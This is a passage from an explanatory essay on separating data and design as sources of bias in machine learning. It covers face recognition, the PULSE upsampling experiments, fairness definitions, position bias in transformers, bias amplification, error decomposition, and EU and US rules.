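| RFW | 100 | 0.879 | 0.637 |
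| BFW | 50 | 0.440 | 0.418 |
| BFW | 100 | 0.641 | 0.344 |
| VGGFace2 | 50 | 0.789 | 0.767 |
| VGGFace2 | 100 | 0.865 | 0.798 |

DeSCon-Hard reduced the gap in every row and also found slightly more true matches. It also reduced the gap with unbalanced training photographs and when another loss, AdaFace, replaced ArcFace. The consistency is encouraging, but several of the results come from testing the same trained networks on different photographs, and the paper reports no repeat runs with different random seeds.

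Some of the improvements may also rest on very few errors. All the RFW gaps are close to odd multiples of 1/33, which is what 11 false matches spread over four equally large groups would produce. If there were 11, the smallest possible change in the gap would be 2/33, or about 0.06. The improvement from 0.637 to 0.577 would then mean that just one false match occurred in a different group.

The ArcFace column also tests architecture, since the photographs and the loss stay the same while the number of layers doubles. The deeper network had the larger gap in false matches on all three test sets. But when the researchers chose the best threshold for each ethnic group separately on RFW, the spread in accuracy between groups fell from 0.93 points with 50 layers to 0.67 with 100. Most operators use a single threshold, so the larger gap in false matches is more relevant.

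## Cases in which data and design act together

An experiment that changes only the photographs or only the network measures the effect of that change on one system. The same change can have a larger or smaller effect on another system, and then there may be no general answer to how much of a bias comes from data and how much from design. Researchers can find such cases by varying data and design in the same experiment, as they have done with PULSE, the sharpening tool behind the dispute of June 2020.

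### How PULSE finds a face

A generator such as StyleGAN turns a list of several hundred random numbers into a picture of a face. PULSE starts with a random list, generates the face, shrinks it to the size of the blurred input and measures how much the two differ. It then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After repeating this many times, it produces a sharp face that, when shrunk, matches the blurred input almost exactly. PULSE does not change the generator's weights, and it uses only the kinds of lists that the generator normally turns into realistic faces.

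Many faces match the same low-resolution photo, and PULSE returns whichever one its search reaches. Faces that were common in the training photographs are probably easier to reach, because the generator produces them from more of its possible input vectors.

### Cats turned into dogs

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, tested PULSE on cats and dogs because species is easier to label than race. They trained the generator StyleGAN2 three times, on collections that were 20%, 50% and 80% cats. They then shrank new pictures to sizes from 8×8 pixels down to a single pixel, restored them, and used a classifier to count how many animals had changed species.

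They compared PULSE with posterior sampling, which uses the same generator but draws at random from all the originals that could have produced the blurred picture. More likely originals have a higher chance of being drawn. The table gives the errors for 8×8-pixel inputs.

| Cats in training | PULSE, cats wrong | PULSE, dogs wrong | Sampling, cats wrong | Sampling, dogs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
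| 20% | 101 of 125 (81%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 70 of 125 (56%) | 59 of 500 (12%) |
| 50% | 160 of 500 (32%) | 179 of 500 (36%) | 119 of 500 (24%) | 146 of 500 (29%) |
| 80% | 1 of 500 (0.2%) | 123 of 125 (98%) | 71 of 500 (14%) | 94 of 125 (75%) |

With a generator trained mostly on dogs, PULSE turned most cats into dogs and almost never turned dogs into cats. With one trained mostly on cats, the pattern reversed. Posterior sampling made roughly equal numbers of errors in each direction with all three generators. Balancing the training images also largely removed the bias from PULSE, except when the input was a single pixel, where it still got 319 of 500 cats wrong but only 183 of 500 dogs.

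The results for cats show that the share of an error attributed to data or design can depend on which is changed first. Replacing both the unbalanced generator and PULSE lowers the error rate for cats from 81% to 24%, a fall of 57 percentage points. Balancing the data accounts for 49 of those points if it is done first, but 32 if it is done after the method is changed. The change of method accounts for the remaining 8 or 25 points, respectively. Both calculations are correct, and nothing in the experiment favours either order.

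### Why the likeliest answer erases a minority

Jalal and colleagues explain the errors with a short calculation. Suppose that 80% of the animals are dogs, and that a blurred picture is never more than twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. For the most cat-like picture possible, the probability of a dog is

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

"Dog" is therefore the better guess for every picture. A program that always gives the most likely answer will never answer "cat", even though a fifth of the animals are cats and the pictures contain some evidence about which ones. The evidence for a cat would have to be stronger than 4 to 1 to change the answer. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the same picture would have a 2/3 chance of being a cat, and the program would get it right.

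Posterior sampling would return a cat for that picture one time in three. Its errors can also be predicted. A single point carries almost no information about the species, so sampling should return a dog 80% of the time, whether the original was a cat or a dog. It should therefore get 100 of the 125 cats and 100 of the 500 dogs wrong, and the experiment found 102 and 106 errors.

PULSE does not calculate these probabilities, so the argument explains the direction of its errors better than their exact number. Sampling can also make more errors overall. If the pictures contained no information, always answering "dog" would be wrong 20% of the time and sampling 32% of the time. In the two unbalanced tests in the table, PULSE made fewer errors in total than sampling did (111 against 129, and 124 against 165), so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have preferred PULSE.

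### Competing definitions of fairness

Whether posterior sampling is fair depends on the definition. Jalal and colleagues consider several. Representation demographic parity requires that

Pr(output in group *i* | original in group *i*)

be the same for every group, so that members of each group keep their identity equally often. Proportional representation requires that

Pr(output in group *i*) = Pr(original in group *i*),

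so that the outputs contain each group in the same proportion as the inputs.

These two requirements conflict when one group is a majority and the program cannot always tell it from the others. Suppose there are 80 dogs and 20 cats. If the program gets a quarter of each group wrong, it labels 20 dogs as cats and 5 cats as dogs, so its output has 65 dogs and 35 cats. To keep the proportions at 80 and 20, it must make equal numbers of errors in each direction. Ten errors each way would mean getting 12.5% of the dogs and 50% of the cats wrong.

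A stricter version, conditional proportional representation, requires the right proportions for each blurred picture. If a picture has a 2/3 chance of showing a dog, the program should return a dog two-thirds of the time. The program must therefore include randomness, and a user who dislikes one result can run it again. Posterior sampling meets this requirement for any way of dividing people into groups, and Jalal and colleagues prove that no other method does.

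Whether error rates are equal depends on how the groups are defined. Suppose 80% of each of three groups, white, South Asian and East Asian people, come out as their own group, and another 10% of each Asian group come out as the other Asian group. The error rates for the three groups are equal. If an auditor combines the two Asian groups, 90% of Asian people come out as Asian, but only 80% of white people come out as white. Jalal and colleagues see this as a serious weakness because racial categories have no agreed boundaries.

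Their preferred definition also has weaknesses, some of which they acknowledge. When there are two groups, the smaller one always has the higher error rate. Sampling still got 56% of cats wrong when cats were the minority. Someone in the smaller group may care more about this rate than about the proportions in the output. Giving the groups equal weight before sampling would equalise the rates, but the developer would then have to choose the groups. The definitions also ignore image quality, so a program could meet them while producing worse pictures of one group.

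The experiment used test sets with the same mixture of animals as the training data. If the error rates stayed the same, the generator trained on 20% cats would produce 279 cats and 721 dogs when given images of 500 cats and 500 dogs. Posterior sampling reproduces the proportions in the training data, so its results are proportional only for a group of users with the same mixture as that data.

### What each side had right in 2020

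LeCun was right that the training data determine which group such a tool defaults to. Reversing the mixture of cats and dogs reversed the errors, much as he had predicted for photographs from Senegal. But the rest of the system affects how often the tool defaults to that group, as his critics argued. With the same generator, PULSE changed the species of far more minority animals than posterior sampling did.

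Results for human faces are less clear. Jalal and colleagues show that posterior sampling restored the picture of Obama and several other faces more faithfully than PULSE did, but they used a different generator for each method. For faces, they counted errors in age and glasses, but not race.

*Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) varied both the upsampling method and the training data. The researchers trained five methods on about 87,000 photographs of faces, spread almost evenly over seven racial categories, and again on about 20,000, of which more than 80% showed white people. They tested every version on 200 faces from each category, shrunk to 16×16 pixels, and used a classifier to check whether each restored face had the same race as the original.

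pSp uses a second network to choose the generator's numbers in one step. Its variant, fair-pSp, is designed to treat groups more equally. DDRM restores pictures with a diffusion model. In the last two columns of the table, 0 means that every category had the same error rate.

| Method | Race changed, mostly white training | Race changed, balanced training | Unevenness, mostly white training | Unevenness, balanced training |
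|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| pSp | 56% | 37% | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| fair-pSp | 46% | 30% | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Changing the training photographs almost halved DDRM's errors but made little difference to posterior sampling. Someone who tested only DDRM would probably blame the data, but comparing the methods only on the mostly white collection would show a large effect of design. Balanced photographs made PULSE fairer, but it still changed the race of most faces and was less fair than the other four methods trained on the same photographs. None of the methods passed a statistical test for equal error rates, even after balanced training.

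The balanced collection was also more than four times as large, so some of the improvement may come from the additional photographs. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the methods respond differently to a change of data more strongly than the claim that balance caused the improvement.

The generator can add to the imbalance before PULSE starts searching. Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, compared the faces StyleGAN2 generates with the photographs it was trained on, Flickr-Faces-HQ. They used a score that is 0 when half the faces have a characteristic and rises as the split becomes less even. The score for Black and non-Black faces was 0.576 in the photographs and 0.603 in the generated pictures, which correspond to about 2.5% and 1.8% Black faces if they used natural logarithms. The imbalance also grew for the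 other characteristics they tested, including glasses and age. They then obtained nearly balanced pictures from the same generator by choosing its input numbers differently, without changing its weights.

### Position bias from masks, encodings and data

Data and design also interact in the position bias of language models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, trained small attention networks on an artificial task that let them control where the answer appeared. Each sequence contained eight items, each followed by its label, and then a ninth item from the same class as at least one of them, which the network had to label. The test used new classes, so the network had to find the answer in the sequence rather than rely on memory.

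In some training datasets, the answer was equally likely to be at any position. In others, it was always first, always in the middle, always last, or first in half the examples and last in the other half. The researchers combined these datasets with different attention masks and position encodings, and averaged the results over five runs.

When the data favoured no position, networks with a causal mask did better on answers near the start. Adding layers strengthened this bias with every position encoding tested, while encodings that favour nearby tokens weakened it. Design alone therefore produced a position bias, but not the U-shaped one, in which accuracy is lowest for answers in the middle.

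In this experiment, the U-shaped bias appeared only when the training data favoured both the start and the end of the input, and only in networks with a position encoding. With the same data, a network with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the start. A network with neither treats its input as an unordered collection, so no training data could teach it to prefer a position.

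Wu and colleagues also explain why adding layers favours the start even when an encoding favours nearby tokens. Each layer lets a token pass information to itself or to any later token. In a network of *t* + 1 layers, information from a token *x* places back can reach the current token by

C(*t* + *x*, *x*)

different routes, a number that grows with distance. An encoding such as ALiBi reduces the contribution of each route by a factor of about e^(−*mx*), where *m* sets the strength of the preference for nearby tokens. The two effects balance at about

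*x* = *t* / (e^*m* − 1).

At *m* = 0.8, the value used in the experiments, the most influential token is about 1.6 places back in a three-layer network and about 8.2 places back in an eleven-layer one. These distances are approximate because the formula ignores constant factors.

This does not necessarily contradict Chowdhury, who found a U-shaped pattern in untrained networks but measured influence, not accuracy. The rise at the end of that pattern also covered only the last token. Wu and colleagues do not know whether the ordinary text that full-sized language models learn from favours the start and the end. They think it might, because people remember the start and end of a list best and writers often put important information there.

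### When a person's place in a list reveals their group

A system that favours certain positions in a list is unfair to groups whose members tend to appear in other positions. Alphabetical order can have this effect. Stinson calculated from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. A program that read job applications in alphabetical order and overlooked everyone from X onwards would miss applicants from the first group about nine times as often as white applicants. It could do this without any information about race, and it would read an overlooked application if someone moved it to the top of the pile.

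In one real case, Toronto school boards filled online classes in alphabetical order, which kept mostly Chinese-Canadian children waiting. Stinson uses the case to argue against LeCun's suggestion that the remedy for bias is to fix the data. The list of names was correct, so there was no error in the data to fix. Alphabetical order became unfair only when the boards used it to distribute something scarce.

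Language models that assess job applicants could repeat the problem, because their judgments can depend on the order in which applicants appear as well as on the applicants' group. *With a Grain of SALT* (2024), which used a language model to compare CVs written for a woman and a man, warns that the model may favour whichever CV comes first, and checked how consistent the judgments were across positions. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) separates two versions of the effect by shuffling the CVs and the labels independently. A model may prefer the first CV in a list, or it may prefer a label such as "A" wherever that label appears.

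Models also rank groups differently. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes Rozado's tests of 22 language models in 70 professions. The tests examined both position and gender, and found that nearly all the models preferred women. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found a preference for men in some settings. When models scored anonymised résumés and drew up a shortlist, résumés with details suggesting a man ranked about one place higher on average than those suggesting a woman, in all four ethnic groups studied.

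An order effect can look like a preference for a group. Suppose a model has no preference between men and women but picks the first of two CVs 60% of the time. If the woman's CV comes first in 70% of the pairs, the model picks the woman in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of them. Randomising the order removes this effect from an audit, but it hides any harm that the usual order causes in practice.

These hiring papers therefore do not show that alphabetical lists cause language models to treat ethnic groups unequally. An employer could test this by giving a model the same applicants in alphabetical order and in many random orders, then comparing how often each group is shortlisted.

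### When a model exaggerates its training data

The disappearing cats are an extreme case of bias amplification, in which a model's output is more unbalanced than its training data. One cause is always choosing the most likely answer, which can turn an 80% majority in the data into 100% of the output. Other design choices also affect how much a model amplifies bias.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) trained image classifiers on data with a known imbalance and varied their depth, width and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. As the networks became more powerful, bias amplification first fell and then rose. It also rose as the training set shrank, but fell when the set became very small. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) also found that the strength of such a penalty could greatly change the amplification. In its test on coloured pictures of digits,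 however, larger models reduced bias. The two papers used different tasks and measures, so they do not support a general rule about model size.

Bias amplification can build up if a model's output becomes training data for its successor. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) simulated this with image classifiers that labelled some of the pictures for the next round of training. It links the growth of the bias to calibration error, which here means that the model gives a label more or less often than it should. When this error was small at the start, the bias grew less. In some runs where the model labelled half of the new pictures, the bias shrank, possibly because the growing dataset made the model better calibrated.

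Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, found racial bias in records used to predict reoffending, and more of it in the predictions of common models trained on them. The news organisation ProPublica had published the records, which cover people already scored by COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. The result is therefore better evidence of what standard models do with such records than of how COMPAS's developer built the product. Their division between bias from the data and bias from the model also applies only to the models they tried, since another model could add more or less.

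### Amplification that comes from the comparison

To measure amplification, researchers have to choose which part of the training data to compare with the output, and a poor choice can create an effect that is not there. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, which learned from pictures with captions. They asked it for people in 62 occupations, using prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then compared the share of women in its pictures, *G*, with the share in training pictures whose captions named the same occupation, *T*. Their measure of amplification was

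|*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|,

with both shares in per cent. For engineers, women appeared in 25% of the training pictures but only 10% of the generated ones, so the measure is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

The prompts never mentioned gender, but most captions did, and captions tend to mention a person's gender when it is unusual for the job. For mechanics, 68% of captions for pictures of women stated the person's gender, compared with 30% for pictures of men. Suppose that 20 of 100 pictures of mechanics show women. Excluding the pictures whose captions state gender leaves about 6 women and 56 men, so the share of women falls from 20% to about 10%. A model that perfectly reproduced the gender shares in pictures with captions like its prompt would therefore seem to have halved the share of women.

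The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with captions that were more like the prompts, and finally used the captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
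| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from how the comparison was made. The last figure slightly understates the amplification, because many of those captions specified a gender, which the model nearly always generated. For captions without gender words, amplification was still small, at 2.05 points.

Even the closest matching of captions to prompts left 1.11 points of amplification unexplained for prompts that began "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for those that began "A portrait photo of". The analysis also excluded occupations whose majority gender differed between the training pictures and the output. The cause may matter little to users, who will still mostly get men when they ask for an engineer without specifying gender. But a developer who blamed the model's design for the full 12.57 points would be trying to correct an effect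 that came mostly from how people write captions.

The objection does not apply to the comparison of StyleGAN2 with its training photographs, because StyleGAN2 uses no captions. The classifier used to count the faces could still have labeled generated pictures differently from real ones.

### Swapping the later training of language models

Language models learn in two stages. In pretraining, they learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. In fine-tuning, they learn from a smaller set of examples, often instructions with good answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped fine-tuning data between models to find out which stage shapes their biases.

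The researchers finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction collections, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases. Most were cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment that people also make. To test anchoring, for example, they asked a model to choose a percentage, either directly or after asking whether it would choose more than 74%. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no effect.

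Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. A standard measure of how well groups separate is near 0 when they overlap and 1 when they are completely distinct. It was 0.104 for models grouped by pretraining, 0.028 for models grouped by fine-tuning data, and 0.014 for random groups. Even the pretraining groups therefore overlapped considerably. Individual biases also varied between seeds, sometimes from almost nothing to a strong effect.

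Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. The swap separates the effects of fine-tuning from those of everything before it, but it does not separate the effects of the pretraining text from those of the architecture, because OLMo and T5 differ in both. The researchers found the same pattern with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, whose architectures are much more alike. This makes the text a more plausible cause, but the two models still differ in other ways.

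The results may also not extend to unfairness toward groups, since only a few of the 32 tests, such as the one for stereotyping, concerned groups of people. Researchers could separate the effect of the text from that of the architecture by pretraining the same network on different collections of text and then fine-tuning every copy on the same instructions. Itzhak and colleagues considered this experiment but judged it too expensive.

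## Choosing where to intervene

A developer who knows where a bias comes from can avoid remedies that cannot work. More photographs will not remove blur caused by mean squared error, and a new upsampling layer will not remove a grid learnt from JPEG files. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), which traces harm through the stages of building a system, notes that regulators and the people affected by a system can use the same knowledge to question the system.

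### The case for changing the design

Hooker argued in 2021 that researchers turn to the data too readily. To repair a training set by resampling or reweighting, a developer must know in advance which groups are at risk and have labels for each person's group and for every proxy that could reveal it. Hooker thinks this is usually infeasible with real data. Datasets categorize race and gender inconsistently, and many people find requests for such details intrusive. Yet *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) points out that most proposed fairness methods need this information.

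Collecting new data can also do harm. According to Prospect's *How to make better algorithms*, Google allegedly sent contractors to American cities to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for $5 gift cards.

Developers can change a design choice without collecting more data. Hooker's main examples are compression and differential privacy, both of which can reduce accuracy most for rare groups. She also includes the length of training, because networks tend to learn rare and difficult examples late, and stopping early mainly reduces accuracy on those. Developers can also use compression to find the people at risk without group labels. They run the full and compressed networks on the same examples and have a person inspect the ones where the outputs differ.

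The evidence on privacy is more mixed than Hooker's essay suggests. Later work summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compared private and ordinary models of equal accuracy and found similar gaps between groups. This could be consistent with the earlier finding by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, because private training usually lowers accuracy, and less accurate models may have wider gaps. The later result suggests that a developer who needs privacy should try to make the private model more accurate before abandoning it.

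Most of Hooker's examples are choices that make a gap worse, and the remedy is to undo them. Narrowing an existing gap without group labels is harder. Posterior sampling does this for enlarged pictures, but the architecture search by Dooley and colleagues and the DeSCon-Hard loss both relied on group labels.

Any remedy also needs demographic labels in the test set, or nobody can tell whether it worked. Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues (2021) agree with Hooker that design matters, but stress in *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* that an audit requires demographic details about each person. Hooker's point about cost still holds, because a test set is much smaller than a training set. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled 1,270 people, whereas a face recognition network may learn from millions of photographs.

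### What a new design cannot supply

If two patients have identical records and only one will die, no architecture can tell them apart. The program needs another measurement.

Wrong labels are harder to notice. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors diagnosed 90 in the first group but 60 in the second, where many patients had symptoms the doctors did not recognise. A program that learns the doctors' rule perfectly also finds 90 and 60, so it makes no mistakes when judged against their records. A developer who compares architectures on these records will choose the one that copies the doctors best. A loss function that forces equal rates of diagnosis would make the program flag more people in the second group, but the records do not show which of the undiagnosed people have the disease.

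*In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* (Ghassemi and Nsoesie, 2022) warns that machine learning traditionally assumes that data and labels reflect objective truth. It links the problems of health data to a long history of discrimination. Correcting inaccurate labels requires either people who can re-examine the cases or a better measure of the disease.

### Splitting the gap into three parts

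In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) offer a more exact way to match remedies to causes. They divide each group's average error into noise, bias and variance, using "bias" in its statistical rather than moral sense.

For predictions of a number, let *Y* be the true outcome and *y*\* the best prediction that anyone could make from the available information. Suppose that the developer trains the same kind of model on many different samples of data. Let *ŷ* be one model's prediction and *ȳ* the average prediction of them all. Then

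noise = E[(*Y* − *y*\*)²]

bias = (*ȳ* − *y*\*)²

variance = E[(*ŷ* − *ȳ*)²].

Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction. Bias is the error of the typical model compared with that best prediction, and variance is the error that comes from having trained on one sample instead of another. The three add up to the expected squared error, so the gap between groups A and B is

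|(noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)|.

In an invented example, a program predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. Half the patients in group A stay 4 days and half stay 6, while half the patients in group B stay 2 days and half stay 8. Nothing in the records separates short stays from long ones, so the best prediction is 5 days for everyone. Two models, each trained on a different sample, predict 4.5 and 5.5 days for group A, and 5 and 9 days for group B.

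| Part of the error (invented figures) | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Bias | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.25 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Total | 1.25 | 17 | 15.75 |

Each part calls for a different remedy. A difference in bias suggests that the type of model fits one group better than the other, as a straight line might fit one group's data but miss a curve in the other's. A more flexible model could remove up to 4 of the 15.75. A difference in variance often means that one group has too few examples for a flexible model, so more examples could remove up to 3.75. The remaining 8 would persist even with a perfect model trained on unlimited records. To reduce it, the hospital would have to collect other information, such as the result of a blood test that distinguishes group B's short stays from its long ones.

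Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap in error only by using more information or by adding bias or variance. In the example, a developer with the best possible model could equalise the errors by predicting about 7.8 days for everyone in group A. This would add 8 to group A's error and leave group B's unchanged.

The three parts do not correspond neatly to design and data. Variance depends on both, since a developer can reduce it with more examples or with a simpler model, though the simpler model may have more bias. Bias can also depend on the data. In the one-weight model described earlier, 90 examples had the answer 0 and 10 had the answer 1, and training settled on a prediction of 0.1 for all of them. If the inputs reveal which group an example belongs to, the best predictions are 0 and 1, so the rare group's error of 0.81 is all bias.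 A thousand times as many examples in the same proportions would leave that error unchanged. Adding a second weight would remove it. Training on equal numbers from each group would move the prediction to 0.5 and cut the rare group's error to 0.25.

### Estimating the parts

Variance is the easiest part to estimate. The developer draws many samples from the training data, trains a model on each and measures how much the models' predictions differ. Noise and bias are harder to estimate because both depend on the best possible prediction, which is usually unknown. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) concludes that experiments often cannot estimate them directly.

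Two indirect methods help. When a developer compares two models on the same task, the noise is the same for both and cancels out, which makes it possible to estimate the difference in their bias. A developer can also train on steadily larger samples and fit the curve

error = α*n*^(−β) + δ,

where *n* is the number of examples. The first term shrinks as *n* grows, and δ is what remains with unlimited data, namely the noise and any lasting bias. If the error is 30% with 100 examples, 20% with 400 and 15% with 1,600, each fourfold increase halves the part above 10%. More data of the same kind would then never bring the error below 10%.

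Chen and colleagues applied this method to a model that used census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. The model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, and it wrongly labelled 3.3% of lower-earning women and 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners. The gap in missed high earners fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and more records would narrow it further, to about 4 points with unlimited data, based on the curves. The gap in wrong labels was already about 8 points, the level predicted for unlimited data, so more records would not help with that error.

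Chen and colleagues then looked for groups in which the gap was unusually wide. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men, compared with 54.3% and 46.1% in all other occupations. They suggest that the records may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, so finer job categories could help. In hospital records, error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which shows where extra measurements or records might be most useful. In predictions of book ratings, by contrast, their curves suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might close the gap completely.

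The method makes strong assumptions. It treats the recorded labels as true, and Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in labels. It assumes that new data will resemble the old and that the fitted curve will continue. It also treats training as fixed once the data are chosen, so a developer has to measure the effect of the random seed separately.

### An order for the tests

A developer can diagnose the source of a bias by running the experiments from earlier sections, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. Before running any of them, the developer needs a measure of the bias and a test set on which the groups' examples are comparable.

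1. Run the untrained network with several sets of random weights. If the pattern is there, training did not create it, though the test inputs may have. If it is absent, the design could still produce it during training.
2. Train the existing system again with different seeds. This shows how much the result varies by chance. If a gap comes and goes, more data or an average over several models may reduce it.
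3. Change one design choice, keep the data the same and repeat the seeds.
4. Restore the original design and change one thing about the data, such as the mixture of groups, the number of examples or the labels.
5. If both kinds of change have an effect, vary them together to find out whether each still works in the presence of the other.

*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which calls for a science of how models develop during training, gives reasons for the first two steps. Some methods for explaining what a network has learnt also produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, so comparing a trained network with a randomly initialised one can expose a false finding. Even broad conclusions about a model can depend on the random seed used to train it.

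Repeated runs also make smaller effects detectable, because averaging *r* runs of each version divides the chance difference between them by √*r*. In the speech recognition study by Ginjala and colleagues, nine runs of each version would lower the threshold for a meaningful difference in the ethnic gap from 0.30 to about 0.10.

For a checkerboard pattern, the developer can usually stop at the third step, once resizing before convolving has removed it. If a grid remains, the next possible cause is strided convolutions in the discriminator or loss network. The training pictures are worth checking for JPEG blocks only after that.

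A developer investigating a gap in face recognition performance needs every step of the procedure. The first step should include matching the photographs by their raw pixels, as described earlier. The fifth step is necessary because both design and data have changed the gap between men and women in experiments. Training two networks on each of two training sets, with five seeds per combination, already takes 20 runs.

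One would still have to choose a remedy after seeing the results. In the experiments by Cherepanova and colleagues, doubling the number of photographs helped women more than changing the mixture did, as one would expect if variance were a large part of the error for women. A gap that persists as the data grow may come from noise, for example if hair or make-up hides the features that distinguish two women. In that case, better-controlled photographs could help more than a different architecture.

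### When retraining is out of reach

Developers can train a small face recognition network twenty times, but doing the same with the largest language models would be too expensive. They can instead test smaller versions and hope the result carries over. Biderman and colleagues report that this works well for predicting a model's loss, which laboratories routinely forecast from smaller runs. Methods for forecasting a model's bias are much less developed, and accuracy gaps have grown with model size in one family of models and shrunk in another.

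Developers can also measure the bias in copies saved during training. In research on memorisation cited by Biderman and colleagues, partly trained copies of a large model predicted its final behaviour better than smaller finished models did. If the bias starts to grow, the developer could change the mixture of data before training ends, but nobody yet knows how to calculate the right mixture. For example, training an image generator on pictures that match official employment statistics for women in each profession is not enough to make its output match them, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that would.

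Companies therefore often correct the output without fixing the cause. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 responded to prompts such as "CEO" mostly with white men, the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied, but Biderman and colleagues object that the model was as biased as before. The patch may be adequate for a user who wants varied pictures, but it does nothing for prompts the company did not anticipate.

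People who only use a finished model have fewer options. They can audit it, put documents or job applications in random order, adjust a threshold or choose another product. If the developer has published the weights, users can also compare the full model with a compressed version on the groups they care about. Without the training data, they cannot change the mix of data and retrain the model, so they may have to reduce a gap between groups without learning its cause.

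### European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its most specific duties on bias in an article about data, which applies to high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to manage their training, validation and test data, including where the data came from, how people labelled them and what they are supposed to measure. They must also examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, and take measures against them. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that the data, "including the labels", should be as free of errors as possible.

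The article's list begins with "the relevant design choices", but the list is about managing datasets. It does not clearly cover a provider that trains on well-managed data and then widens a gap between groups by compressing the network. Other parts of the Act address design less directly, by requiring providers to manage risks to fundamental rights and to document their main design choices and what the system optimises.

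As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties apply. An amendment that took effect in July moved their start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems already on the market by the 2027 date will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The delay was partly meant to let companies see the technical standards before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

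One change directly relevant to Hooker's argument already applies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets more organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Previously only providers of high-risk systems could do this. Now providers of other systems and models can too, as can organisations that use AI systems. They may do so only where strictly necessary and where synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice. They must restrict access to the data, share them with nobody else and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The permission applies whatever the cause of the bias, so a company could use it to test a new loss function as well as a new dataset. It creates no new duty to look for bias and does not make people more willing to disclose their ethnicity.

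### Technical standards

Standards documents cover design more explicitly, but they are voluntary. The International Organization for Standardization's 2021 technical report on bias in AI discusses engineering decisions, such as the choice of algorithm, alongside data. NIST's 2022 report on managing bias traces statistical and computational bias to algorithms as well as datasets, and also covers human and institutional sources.

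Ceccon and colleagues find such documents, and the AI Act, vague about what a developer must do. They propose a "data bias profile" that would report numerical signs of under-representation, wrong labels and proxies in a dataset. The profile could make the duties on data more concrete. But two networks trained on the same dataset would share one profile, even if one had a much wider gap, so a regulator would still need to test the finished systems.

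### The American argument for a fairer model

American discrimination law starts from outcomes, so it can apply to any part of a system. In employment, for example, a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. The employer can defend the practice as a business necessity, but the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served the same purpose with less discrimination.

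Emily Black and colleagues apply this reasoning to machine learning in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently. Black and colleagues argue that companies in areas such as credit, housing and employment should therefore have a duty to search for a less discriminatory model, which might use different data, a different architecture or a different random seed.

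Ganesh and colleagues' experiments with random seeds support the premise but also point to a risk. If a company trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the smallest gap, chance alone will typically put that gap almost two standard deviations below the average. Some of the improvement may disappear when the model is used on new people, so the company should confirm it on fresh test data. A search that measures accuracy against biased labels has a more serious problem, because it may reject the models that come closest to the truth.

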